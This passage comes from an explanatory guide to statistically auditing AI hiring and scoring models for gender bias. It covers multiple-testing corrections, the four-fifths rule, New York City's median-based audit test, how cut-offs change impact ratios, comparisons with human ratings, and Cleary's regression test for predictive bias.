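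The medical study includes such a test. For each assessment, Liu and colleagues subtracted BERT's prediction from the human score, then compared these differences between women and men to see whether women received less positive comments than men with the same score. The average difference for women minus the average difference for men also equals the human gap minus the model's gap. This difference between the gaps was far from significant (p = 0.517), so the study provides no good evidence that BERT's gap was smaller than the human one, but it doesn't show that the two were equal either.

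Sample size may also explain part of the contrast. The human comparison used all 3,162 assessments. The paper doesn't report the size of BERT's gap, or whether BERT's scores were tested on every assessment or only on the 15% held out from training. The human gap of 0.08 would typically give a p-value of about 0.27 in a random 15% of the assessments. Some students and supervisors also appear more than once, which makes all of these p-values less reliable.

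### Testing many scores or jobs

One model may produce scores for many qualities and many jobs, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If none of HireVue's 15 competency scores had a true gap and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. An auditor testing 1,746 positions separately at that level should expect about 87 false alarms if no position has a true gap.

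Several corrections deal with this. Suppose an auditor tests five jobs and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.40.

| Method | Rule | Jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Flag every p below 0.05 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Compare the smallest p with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on; flag everything up to the last p that meets its threshold | 3 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest p with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on; stop at the first that misses | 2 |
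| Bonferroni | Compare every p with 0.05/5 | 1 |

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm flags at least as many true gaps, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs, which suits an auditor who will investigate each one. Tang and colleagues combine Benjamini–Hochberg with their stricter test when auditing many groups at once.

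Correcting for multiple comparisons makes gaps harder to detect, which benefits a vendor hoping to find none. Liu and colleagues applied Holm's method to 16 themes in the medical students' comments. The only difference that remained significant was in mentions of families, babies or children, which appeared in 18.4% of comments about women and 8.3% of those about men. Words such as "outstanding" and "exceptional" appeared in 20.6% of comments about women and 17.0% of those about men. That difference would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value of roughly 0.01, but the correction raised the p-value to 0.13.

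Equivalence tests, by contrast, need no correction for multiple testing when a vendor claims that all 15 of its scores are free of meaningful gaps. The vendor has to pass all 15 tests, so extra tests only make passing harder. If each test had 80% power and the tests were independent, a model with no true gaps would pass them all only 3.5% of the time. The real figure would be higher because scores based on the same answers tend to rise and fall together, but the vendor would still need far more than 1,713 women and 1,713 men for a margin of ±0.1.

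## From average scores to who is selected

An applicant passes or fails an employer's cut-off on her own score, whatever her group's average. Two groups with nearly identical averages can therefore pass at different rates. Anyone who infers from similar averages that a model is fair is assuming that the pass rates are similar too, which auditors can check by counting who passes in each group.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

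The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the group that passes most often:

selection rate = number who pass / number who apply

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the employer in the earlier example, with 200 female and 300 male applicants, advances 60 women and 70 men. The selection rates are 30% and 23.3%, so the impact ratio for men is 0.233 / 0.300 = 0.78. This is just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate, in this case men.

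To find out whether chance could explain the difference, an auditor can use a two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 130/500 = 0.26.

z = (0.300 − 0.233) / √[0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/300)] = 1.67

The p-value is 0.10, so the difference isn't significant even though the ratio is below 0.8. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of four million applications that went through one vendor's software, counts a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. By that standard, this employer's result would not count as adverse impact.

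Yet the average scores of these 500 applicants did differ significantly by gender (p = 0.027). Reducing each score to a pass or fail discards how far the applicant was from the cut-off, so a test of selection rates usually needs more applicants to detect the same underlying gap.

### One effect size, many impact ratios

Keep the women's average at 3.60 and the men's at 3.50, and assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.50, so that d is 0.20. The share of a group that passes a cut-off c is

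1 − Φ((c − group's average) / 0.50)

With a cut-off of 4.24, 10% of women (1 − Φ(1.28)) and 6.9% of men (1 − Φ(1.48)) pass. The last column of the table below gives the largest d, to two decimal places, that would keep the impact ratio at about 0.8 or above if the same share of the higher-scoring group passed.

| Cut-off | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio for men | Largest d that meets the four-fifths rule |
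|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.96 | 90% | 86% | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 3.60 | 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 3.94 | 25% | 19% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 4.24 | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 4.76 | 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The ratio drops below 0.8 once fewer than about 36% of women pass. The same model, scoring the same people, would therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at an employer that advances half of its female applicants and break it at one that advances a tenth. This happens because shifting a bell curve down by a fifth of a standard deviation barely changes the proportion of people above a low cut-off, but removes a large part of the small group above a high one.

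HireVue's argument that small gaps in scores lead to very similar passing rates seems right for its mixed pool. The largest gender gap in that pool, a d of 0.05, would give an impact ratio of 0.87 even if only 1% of the higher-scoring group passed. The argument is weaker for the first of the four employers HireVue examined separately, where d was −0.14. The impact ratio for women would be 0.89 if half the men passed, but 0.78 if only a tenth did.

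An auditor can also use the table to choose the margin for an equivalence test. If an employer advances about a tenth of its applicants and wants to meet the four-fifths rule, a margin of 0.2 is too wide.

An auditor who counts passes has the least evidence at strict cut-offs, where the ratio of selection rates is most sensitive to a difference in averages. Detecting a true d of 0.20 with 80% power requires 393 people in each group if the auditor compares averages. A z-test on selection rates needs roughly 620 in each group if half of the higher-scoring group passes, 1,280 if a tenth does and 6,800 if a hundredth does. Few employers have that many applicants for one job, so the averages remain useful evidence, provided the auditor works out what they imply at the cut-off.

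Small biases also add up over many decisions. Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men would have scored alike, but a model takes 0.10 points off every woman's score. At a cut-off that would have passed 1,000 women, about 690 now pass. For a recruiter with 20 female applicants, an average of 1.4 would pass instead of 2, a difference nobody would notice. *Bias in context* (Hardy, Tey and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effect of biased evaluations across a wide range of hiring scenarios and concluded that small biases have big consequences. The study covered hiring evaluations generally, but the arithmetic is the same for software.

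### Equal averages with unequal spreads

So far, both groups' scores have had the same spread. Now suppose women and men both average exactly 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the standard deviation is 0.8 for women and 1 for men. Then d is zero, and with enough applicants the model would pass an equivalence test at any margin.

A cut-off of 6.28 passes 10% of men. It is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for men but 1.60 above the average for women, using each group's own standard deviation, so only 5.5% of women pass. The impact ratio is therefore 0.55, which is worse than any in the table above. At a cut-off that passes 1% of men, the ratio falls to 0.18.

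At low cut-offs the advantage reverses, because fewer women have very low scores. If 90% of men pass, so do about 95% of women. At a cut-off of 5, half of each group passes and the ratio is 1. This example shows that similar averages don't always mean similar selection rates. The rates are roughly similar when the averages are close, the spreads are similar and the employer isn't very selective. If a vendor publishes only averages, readers can't compare the spreads and usually can't tell how selective the employer is.

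Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that employers or vendors could exploit a test of selection rates by choosing a cut-off that equalises them, even though the underlying rankings favour one group. If a recruiter then works down the list from the top, the rankings still determine who gets an interview, although the first screen passes its audit.

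### New York City's median test

New York City requires bias audits for many automated hiring tools, and its rules had to cover software that produces scores without a cut-off. According to *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) first considered a ratio of average scores. That would have been a very weak test. In the example with averages of 3.60 and 3.50, the ratio is 0.97. It would fall below 0.8 only if men averaged less than 2.88, which is 1.44 standard deviations below the women's average.

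The final version, in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), uses a "scoring rate" instead:

scoring rate = number in the group who score above the median of the whole sample / number in the group

A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median, the middle score among all applicants. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In the official example, 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women score above the median, giving women a ratio of 0.82. The rule sets no minimum acceptable ratio. If the tool itself selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor has to use actual selection rates instead.

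When applied to scores, the method therefore treats every employer as if it advanced the top half of applicants. In the example with a d of 0.20, the ratio is 0.85 at the median but 0.58 for the employer that advances 1% of women. In the example with equal averages and unequal spreads, the ratio is 1.00 at the median but 0.55 or 0.18 at the stricter cut-offs. In the official example, if scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, women's ratio would fall from 0.82 at the median to about 0.64 at a cut-off that passed a tenth of the men. That example also has so few applicants that chance could explain the gap at the median, since a z-test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

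Coarse scores also cause problems for a median cutoff. When an LLM rates applicants from 1 to 5 and the median is 4, only applicants with a 5 count as above the median, and they may be a small minority. If more than half of all applicants get a 5, nobody scores above the median and the ratio is zero divided by zero.

Filippi and colleagues, who all worked at the audit firm Holistic AI, tested the median method on real scores for 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it passed everyone above 50. For each model, the researchers compared the impact ratios at the median with those at the real cut-off, by gender and by ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, a group's ratio was below 0.8 under one method but not the other. In three of these, it was below 0.8 only at the real cut-off. The clearest case was a model whose ratio for candidates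 of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at 50.

All four disagreements concerned ethnicity, so this dataset contains no example of the median test missing a gender gap by that standard. The real cut-off was also fairly lenient, in the middle of the scale. A company that advanced only the top few per cent of applicants would be a harder test of the method.

As alternatives, Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants fails, and let π(p) be the weight given to that cut-off. Then

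AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, AucDI is the average impact ratio over all cut-offs, and PfDI is the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The researchers provisionally treat 0.8 as the pass mark for both. For the two examples above, with equal numbers of women and men, the measures come out as follows.

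| Scores | Ratio at the median | Ratio when a tenth of the higher-passing group passes | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.20, equal spreads | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| d = 0, standard deviations of 0.8 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

PfDI flags both models, but AucDI passes both, because the many lenient cut-offs outweigh the few strict ones. Averaging over cut-offs that no employer uses is not much better than looking only at the median. Adjusting the weights could fix this if the auditor knew roughly how selective employers are, and Filippi and colleagues agree that anyone who knows the actual cut-off should use it. A vendor with many customers could publish the impact ratio at several cut-offs, so that each employer could look up the ratio for its own.

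They also suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two groups' pass rates at any cut-off. It can detect unequal spreads that a comparison of averages would miss. But in the second example the largest difference is only about 5 percentage points, so the test would need well over a thousand applicants in each group to detect it reliably.

Before the rule was final, Holistic AI raised a related objection, that bimodal distributions (those with two peaks) could make the metric for scores misleading. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) lists the comment. The department kept the median, and the rule took effect in July 2023. Its method is at least simple, and it doesn't let auditors choose a cut-off that makes a tool look fairer.

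### Criticisms of the four-fifths rule

Whichever cut-off an auditor uses, the four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have broken the rule in the opposite direction. They call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, though even there a z-test gives a p-value of 0.10, compared with 0.61 at the smaller firm.

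False alarms are common in small samples. If ten men and ten women each have a 25% chance of passing, their pass rates will break the four-fifths rule in one direction or the other about 78% of the time. With 100 in each group, this still happens more than a third of the time, and with 1,000 it happens less than 1% of the time.

The rule is also stricter for more selective employers. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants breaks the rule, with a ratio of 0.75, while one that hires 90% and 73% satisfies it, with a ratio of 0.81. If the decisions came from bell-shaped scores with equal spreads, the gap between the groups' average scores would be d = 0.12 at the first employer and d = 0.67 at the second.

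Comparing rejections instead of selections would reverse both verdicts. The first employer rejects nearly equal shares of the two groups, 98% and 98.5%, while the second rejects 10% and 27%, so Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to fail. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio depends on which outcome one counts as positive. Neither ratio is wrong, but an auditor who reports only one should say why. The ratio of selections describes an applicant's chances better when few people pass, and the ratio of rejections matters more when nearly everyone does.

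Watkins and colleagues mainly object that software developers turned a rule of thumb into a definition of fairness. Six of the seven fairness toolkits they examined suggested the 80% threshold. The documentation for one of them, Aequitas, labeled any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 "fair" and applied that range even to error rates, which the original rule does not cover. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and one data scientist who looked for one there took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

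A threshold of this kind becomes less informative once developers aim for it. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often test a model's selection rates, remove the features that contribute to a gap and rebuild the model until it passes. This can remove a real source of unfairness, but it can also produce a model that satisfies the rule only at the tested cut-off.

### The rule as a trigger for inquiry

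The best defence of the four-fifths rule is that its designers never meant it to settle whether a selection process was fair. Watkins and Chen (2024), in a later version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to California guidance from 1972. Enforcement staff there could not realistically run statistical tests, and the drafters settled on a threshold of 80% after one camp favoured 70% and another 90%.

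When federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, they officially explained that it was "a practical means" of keeping attention on serious discrepancies and not a legal definition. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then had up to 80,000 investigations a year to sort through, and a ratio that anyone could calculate from four numbers was a sensible way to decide which to look at first.

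Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. US courts have treated a ratio below 0.8 as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and generally give more weight to significance tests. The guidelines may not last, since the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidance on the subject, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

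The four-fifths rule can be crude when it is used to decide which cases to examine, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. What it misses matters much more when a vendor cites a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness, because the vendor is using it to end the inquiry. Auditors today can run a z-test in seconds and recalculate the ratio at every cut-off, so they have little reason to rely on one ratio, as an enforcement officer in 1972 had to.

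## Whether a gap in scores is bias: comparison with human ratings and job performance

When a scorer passes 30% of women and 23% of men, the women may have given better answers, or the scorer may have favoured them. Either could produce the same scores, so an auditor needs to compare them with something else, usually human ratings of the same answers or later job performance.

### A gap without bias, and bias without a gap

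Measurement bias is systematic error that gives different scores to groups whose members have the same true level of a quality. The mean gap, women minus men, has two parts:

mean gap = (women's average true level − men's average true level) + (average error for women − average error for men)

The second bracket is the bias. An audit of averages reveals only the sum of the two brackets.

Booth and colleagues use height to illustrate the difference between a gap in scores and bias. Suppose the men in a group average 175 cm and the women 162 cm. An accurate tape measure would show a gap of −13 cm without being biased. A tape that added 13 cm to every woman's height would be biased, but it would pass any comparison of averages because the two averages would be equal.

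The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, likewise state that a group difference "should trigger heightened scrutiny" but does not in itself show that a test is biased. One of the three, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), cited this passage in defence of college admissions tests. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) compares criticising test results for reflecting social inequality to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". That comparison works only if someone has checked that the test is accurate. A thermometer can be checked against melting ice, but there is no such reference point for teamwork or professionalism.

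A scorer can also give women and men equal average scores because its scores are unrelated to the quality of their answers. If women's answers deserve 3.6 on average and men's 3.4, a program that assigns scores at random will still give both groups the same average and selection rate, apart from chance differences. A trained scorer can produce nearly equal averages if its features carry little information about quality or gender, because all its scores then stay near the overall average.

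*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) reports that an essay-scoring model gave lower-scoring minority groups higher average scores than human graders did. This was probably because the model pulled their predicted scores towards the overall average. Whether that made the scores fairer depends on whether the human graders were right.

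### A model that widened the gap in human ratings

In the main experiment by Booth and colleagues, 511 college students, 62% of them women, recorded answers to six questions for a hypothetical job. At least three trained raters judged each student's hireability, perceived intelligence and five personality traits on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

They then trained a random forest to predict each average from about 7,900 features. About 7,500 came from the words in the transcript, and the rest described the voice, face and body movement. Gender was not a feature, although vocal pitch reveals a good deal about it. Each student's predictions came from a model trained on other students.

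The raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men on hireability, but the model scored them 0.37 higher. Selecting the top 10% by human rating would have passed equal shares of women and men, while selecting by the model's predictions would have passed 11% of women and 8% of men, an impact ratio of 0.70 for men.

The table gives the results for all seven qualities. The "expected" column is a calculation explained below.

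| Quality | Correlation with ratings | d in ratings, women minus men | d expected in predictions | d in predictions | Impact ratio, ratings | Impact ratio, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Openness | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
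| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 0.31 | −0.36 | −1.16 | −0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | 0.13 | – | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

For every quality, d is further from zero in the predictions than in the ratings. The impact ratio is below 0.8 for four of the seven qualities in the ratings and for all seven in the predictions. The agreeableness model barely worked, so its gap is hard to interpret.

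The impact ratio of 0.70 for hireability is weak evidence by itself. It corresponds to roughly 36 women and 15 men among those selected, where equal selection rates would have given about 32 and 19, and a z-test gives a p-value of about 0.2. The increase in d from 0.11 to 0.37 is harder to attribute to chance. The ratings and predictions concern the same students, so we can test the change directly, and it is more than two and a half standard errors.

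### Why a weak model enlarges d

Part of this increase is a matter of arithmetic. When a model makes its squared errors as small as possible, its errors end up uncorrelated with its predictions, because any remaining correlation could be used to improve them. The variances then add up:

variance of ratings = variance of predictions + variance of errors

The predictions account for a share r² of the variance in ratings, where r is the correlation between the two. Taking square roots gives

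standard deviation of predictions = r × standard deviation of ratings

If the model keeps the raters' gap unchanged in points, dividing that gap by the smaller standard deviation gives

d in predictions = d in ratings / r

For hireability, this is 0.11 / 0.43 = 0.26. Booth and colleagues noticed that the predictions ran only from about 3 to 6, while the ratings ran from 1 to 7, and suggested that the narrower range might be contributing to the larger effect sizes.

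A larger effect size affects applicants even when the gap in points hasn't changed, because an employer who takes the top tenth is selecting by rank. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spreads and 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, a d of 0.11 gives an impact ratio of 0.82 and a d of 0.26 gives 0.62. A model can therefore reproduce its raters' average gap exactly and still fail the four-fifths rule when the raters' own scores would pass. A weak model distinguishes poorly between individuals, so any group difference it picks up has more influence on the ranking.

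The formula accounts for only part of the increase. The observed d was 0.37 for hireability, compared with an expected 0.26, and 0.49 for extraversion, compared with an expected 0.19. Some of the excess may come from the approximation. The formula requires an ordinary correlation, but the paper reports rank correlations, and a random forest's predictions may be less spread out than the formula assumes.

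Chance could also easily explain the excess for hireability and might explain the one for extraversion, since the standard errors of the difference between expected and observed d are about 0.19 and 0.17, respectively. If the excess is real, the model gave women more credit than the raters did. This could happen if smiling goes with high extraversion ratings among both women and men, but women smile more often. The model would then raise women's scores for all the extra smiling, while the raters might discount some of it.

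For conscientiousness and emotional stability, the observed d was smaller than expected. By this calculation, the model shrank both gaps by about 40% in points, even though d nearly doubled. An auditor comparing a model with its raters should therefore look at gaps in points as well as effect sizes.

### Starting from equal ratings

In a companion study, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) test more directly whether a model creates a gap that is absent from the human ratings. They collected mock interviews from 733 people, then dropped some of the women to leave 262 women and 262 men whose average hireability ratings differed by no more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. Selecting the top 10% by rating would have given an impact ratio of 1.0.

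They then trained separate models on words, voice, and facial expressions and movement, repeating the process with 100 random splits of the data.

| Features | Correlation with ratings | Average impact ratio at a 10% cut-off | Splits with a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.87 | 30% |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.87 | 28% |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.52 | 99% |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.76 | 73% |

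The words-only model's 30% failure rate is no evidence of a gap, because random selection would fail more often. Only 52 people were selected in each split, and since an impact ratio can't exceed 1, chance differences between the groups can only lower it. Drawing 52 of the 524 people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82, and the ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 46% of draws.

The result for faces and movement is much worse than expected by chance, even allowing for the reuse of the same people in all 100 splits. Adding voice and visual features to the transcript raised the correlation by only 0.01 and lowered the average impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.76. The transcript alone looks like the better option for an employer choosing between these models.

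### Comparing errors by gender

Developers of automated essay scoring have a standard set of checks for comparing a model with human raters. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a framework that Williamson and colleagues proposed in 2012. For each group, the developer compares average human and automated scores and checks how closely the two agree, how reliable the automated scores are, and how well the scores predict a second human rating or an outside measure.

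The first check compares women's and men's average signed errors, where a signed error is the model's score minus the human rating. As in the study of medical students described earlier, the difference between the two averages shows how much the model changed the gender gap in the human ratings.

Positive and negative errors can cancel out in an average, so developers also compare the average size of the errors. A model might be right on average about both groups but much less accurate for individual women than for individual men.

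Correlations within each gender also measure accuracy, but they don't detect a uniform penalty. If a model took half a point off every woman's score, its correlation with the ratings among women would stay the same. In the 511 mock interviews, the hireability correlation was 0.43 for women and 0.44 for men, even though the model had widened the gap between their scores.

Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, compare errors in a commercial interview grader. All three worked for its developer, Aspiring Minds. They collected 5,845 videos from 810 job seekers, mostly in India, the UK and the US, and had at least five people rate each video. The models scored positive emotion, confidence and engagement from the job seekers' faces and voices, but not from what they said. The correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings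 ranged from 0.65 to 0.68.

| Skill | Gender difference in average signed error | As a share of the standard deviation of scores | Average absolute error, women | Average absolute error, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.03 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Confidence | 0.08 | 14% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Engagement | 0.02 | 3% | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The models were slightly more accurate for women on all three skills. The researchers call the differences small because each is under 20% of a standard deviation, but the difference in signed error for confidence is statistically significant. They don't say whether they subtracted the models' scores from the ratings or the reverse, so readers can't tell which gender that error favoured.

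With a cut-off that rejected the bottom third of candidates, women's selection rate was 1.17 times men's using the human ratings and 1.16 times using the model. The model thus kept the raters' gap almost unchanged, but a cut-off that passes two-thirds of candidates is a lenient test.

In *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*, Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023) trained BERT and GPT-3.5 to score high-school students' short written answers to six science questions. Human graders gave girls 0.096 points more than boys on average. When the models were trained on both genders' answers, the gap was 0.108 points for BERT and 0.115 for GPT-3.5. The difference from the human gap was not statistically significant for either model, but a comparison across six questions would probably miss a modest change.

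According to the paper's abstract, these models produced smaller gaps than the human graders, but the averages in its results contradict this. The abstract also states that training on one gender's answers widened the gap, but the reported averages show this in only one of four cases, when GPT-3.5 was trained on boys' answers. In the other three, the gap shrank to between 0.060 and 0.081 points. These smaller gaps would be an improvement only if the human graders had been too generous to girls.

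An LLM that scores applicants without being trained for the task has no human ratings to match, so an auditor has to collect some or find another standard. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) illustrates why this is worth doing, though it studied depression, not hiring. Patients' own reports showed a small gender difference (effect size 0.20) that was not statistically significant. Of the language-model raters, 16% showed a difference in the opposite direction and 14% showed a nominally significant one. Some reversals are unsurprising when the original difference is so uncertain, but an employer shouldn't assume that one LLM's gender gap will resemble another's.

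### When the raters are biased

All these comparisons with ratings treat the human raters as correct. If raters take 0.2 points off every woman's answer, a model that copies them perfectly has no errors, so it passes every test of errors by gender. A model that undid the penalty would appear to favour women by 0.2 points.

It can be hard to tell whether raters are biased, even in a controlled setting. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses recordings of actors performing set lines with a prescribed emotion and intensity. Human raters judged women's recordings to be more intense than men's, even after adjustment for the line and the requested emotion and intensity. The women may have performed more intensely, or the raters may have perceived the same intensity differently. The models' errors relative to those ratings were in the same direction, so if the raters were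 biased, the models added to the bias.

Developers usually try to improve ratings by training the raters, averaging several opinions and dropping raters who disagree with the rest. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between raters, but it doesn't remove a stereotype that most of them share, and dropping the dissenters could make that bias worse. Aspiring Minds removed raters whose scores had an average correlation below 0.5 with those of the other raters. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it can't show whether the remaining raters are right.

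*Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) examines how ratings depend on who gives them. The study had 926 people in the US and 1,133 in India rate interviews from a set of 100 supplied by Aspiring Minds. The Indian participants had experience in human resources. Each participant judged three randomly chosen interviews, so differences in ratings between types of grader were unlikely to come from differences between applicants.

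Graders who said they trusted their feelings, or who tended to hold out for the best possible option, were more willing to hire the people they saw. This leniency need not create a gender gap, because it may apply equally to women and men. But the researchers also found that in India, though not in the US, the link between graders' belief in their own cultural superiority and their ratings depended strongly on the applicant's gender. A model trained on those ratings could learn a gender gap that depended on which graders the developer had recruited.

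The paper also concludes that AI corrected several human biases, because the effects of graders' traits changed sign when the researchers subtracted each human rating from the AI score. The sign change doesn't support this conclusion, because an interview has the same AI score whoever grades it, so subtracting a lenient grader's higher rating leaves a smaller difference. The signs would have reversed even if every AI score had been 50. Two of the five authors worked for Aspiring Minds, whose software produced the scores.

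### Job performance as a yardstick

Employers use hiring scores to find people who will do the job well, so later performance seems a better check on the scores than anyone's opinion of an interview. The psychologist T. Anne Cleary set out the classic test for bias in 1968, in a study of college admissions. Under her test, a score is biased against a group if it consistently predicts worse performance than the group's members go on to achieve.

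To apply Cleary's test, an auditor fits a regression to people whose scores and performance are both known:

performance = a + b × score + c × woman + e × (score × woman)

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If c and e are both zero, the same score predicts the same performance for both genders. Suppose instead that the result is

performance = 2.0 + 0.5 × score + 0.2 × woman

Men who scored 3.0 perform at 3.5 on average, and women with the same score perform at 3.7. The score underpredicts women's performance, so an employer using one cut-off for everyone will reject some women who would have done better than some of the men it hires. If e isn't zero, the size of this error changes with the score.

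Cleary's test can flag a scorer that has no measurement bias. Suppose women's true ability averages 3.7 and men's 3.5, performance equals ability, and the score is ability plus random error of the same kind for everyone. If ability accounts for 70% of the variance in scores within each gender, the best estimate of a person's ability is

0.7 × own score + 0.3 × average for their gender

At any given score, women will outperform men by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points, and this difference grows as the score becomes less reliable. Given enough data, Cleary's test will therefore indicate bias against women, even though the scorer treats equally able women and men alike.

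Scores are also hard to compare with job performance in practice because, as Teodorescu and colleagues point out, an employer's records don't show how rejected applicants would have done. In the teaching study by Rottman and colleagues, fewer than half of the applicants had performance ratings.

An auditor who applies Cleary's test only to hired applicants can mistake a recruiter's bias for the scorer's. Suppose half of the applicants who scored 3.5 would perform at 4 and half at 3, whatever their gender. A recruiter who can tell them apart in a later interview hires all the men but only the stronger women. The hired women perform at 4.0 on average and the men at 3.5, so the auditor concludes that the scorer underrates women by half a point. If the recruiter instead held men to a higher standard, the auditor could miss a real bias against women in the scores.

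The performance figures may also be biased, since in many jobs they are managers' ratings. Kordsmeyer et al. (2026), in *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions*, examined the appraisals of 20,199 employees at a multinational wholesale company. Men received higher ratings than women, but the differences were small to negligible. They varied with the gender mix of the department and, to some extent, with the manager's gender. That pattern might come from managers' attitudes, but departments with different gender mixes may also do different kinds of work.

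If managers and the scorer share a bias, Cleary's test can miss it completely. Suppose the relationship for men is

manager's rating = 2.0 + 0.5 × score

A man with a score of 4.0 then gets a rating of 4.0. An equally able woman gets a score of 3.6 because the scorer takes off 0.4 points, and later a performance rating of 3.8 because her manager takes off 0.2. The formula for men also predicts 3.8 for her (2.0 + 0.5 × 3.6). If the same deductions apply to every woman, c and e are both zero and the scorer passes, even though both the scorer and the managers mark women down.

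Measures such as sales or output depend less on a manager's opinion than performance ratings do, but managers may still decide who gets the best territory or the easiest shifts. Hiring decisions are a poorer measure of job performance. Singhania and colleagues compared their scores with interview outcomes for 341 applicants at three companies and found correlations from 0.10 to 0.52. The correlations show that the scores partly agree with what interviewers want, but they don't show that high scorers do better work or that the interviewers were fair.

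### Why equal selection and equal errors can conflict

Even with a perfect measure of job performance, an employer may have to choose between kinds of equality. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would do the job well. A scorer passes 80% of the people who would do well and 20% of those who wouldn't, regardless of gender.

| | Would do well and pass | Would not do well and pass | Total who pass | Share of those passing who would do well |
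|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56 | 86% |
| Men | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44 | 73% |

The scorer makes errors at the same rates for both genders, but the impact ratio for men is 44/56 = 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. A scorer that made no errors would pass 60 women and 40 men, a ratio of 0.67. To pass 50 of each, the employer would have to reject ten women who would have done well and accept ten men who wouldn't.

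In general, a group's selection rate is

selection rate = q × h + (1 − q) × f

where q is the share of the group who would do well, h is the share of those people who pass, and f is the share of the others who pass. If h and f are the same for women and men, then

women's selection rate − men's selection rate = (women's q − men's q) × (h − f)

In the example this is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. It is zero only if the two groups have the same q or if h equals f. When h equals f, the scorer can't distinguish people who would do well from people who wouldn't.

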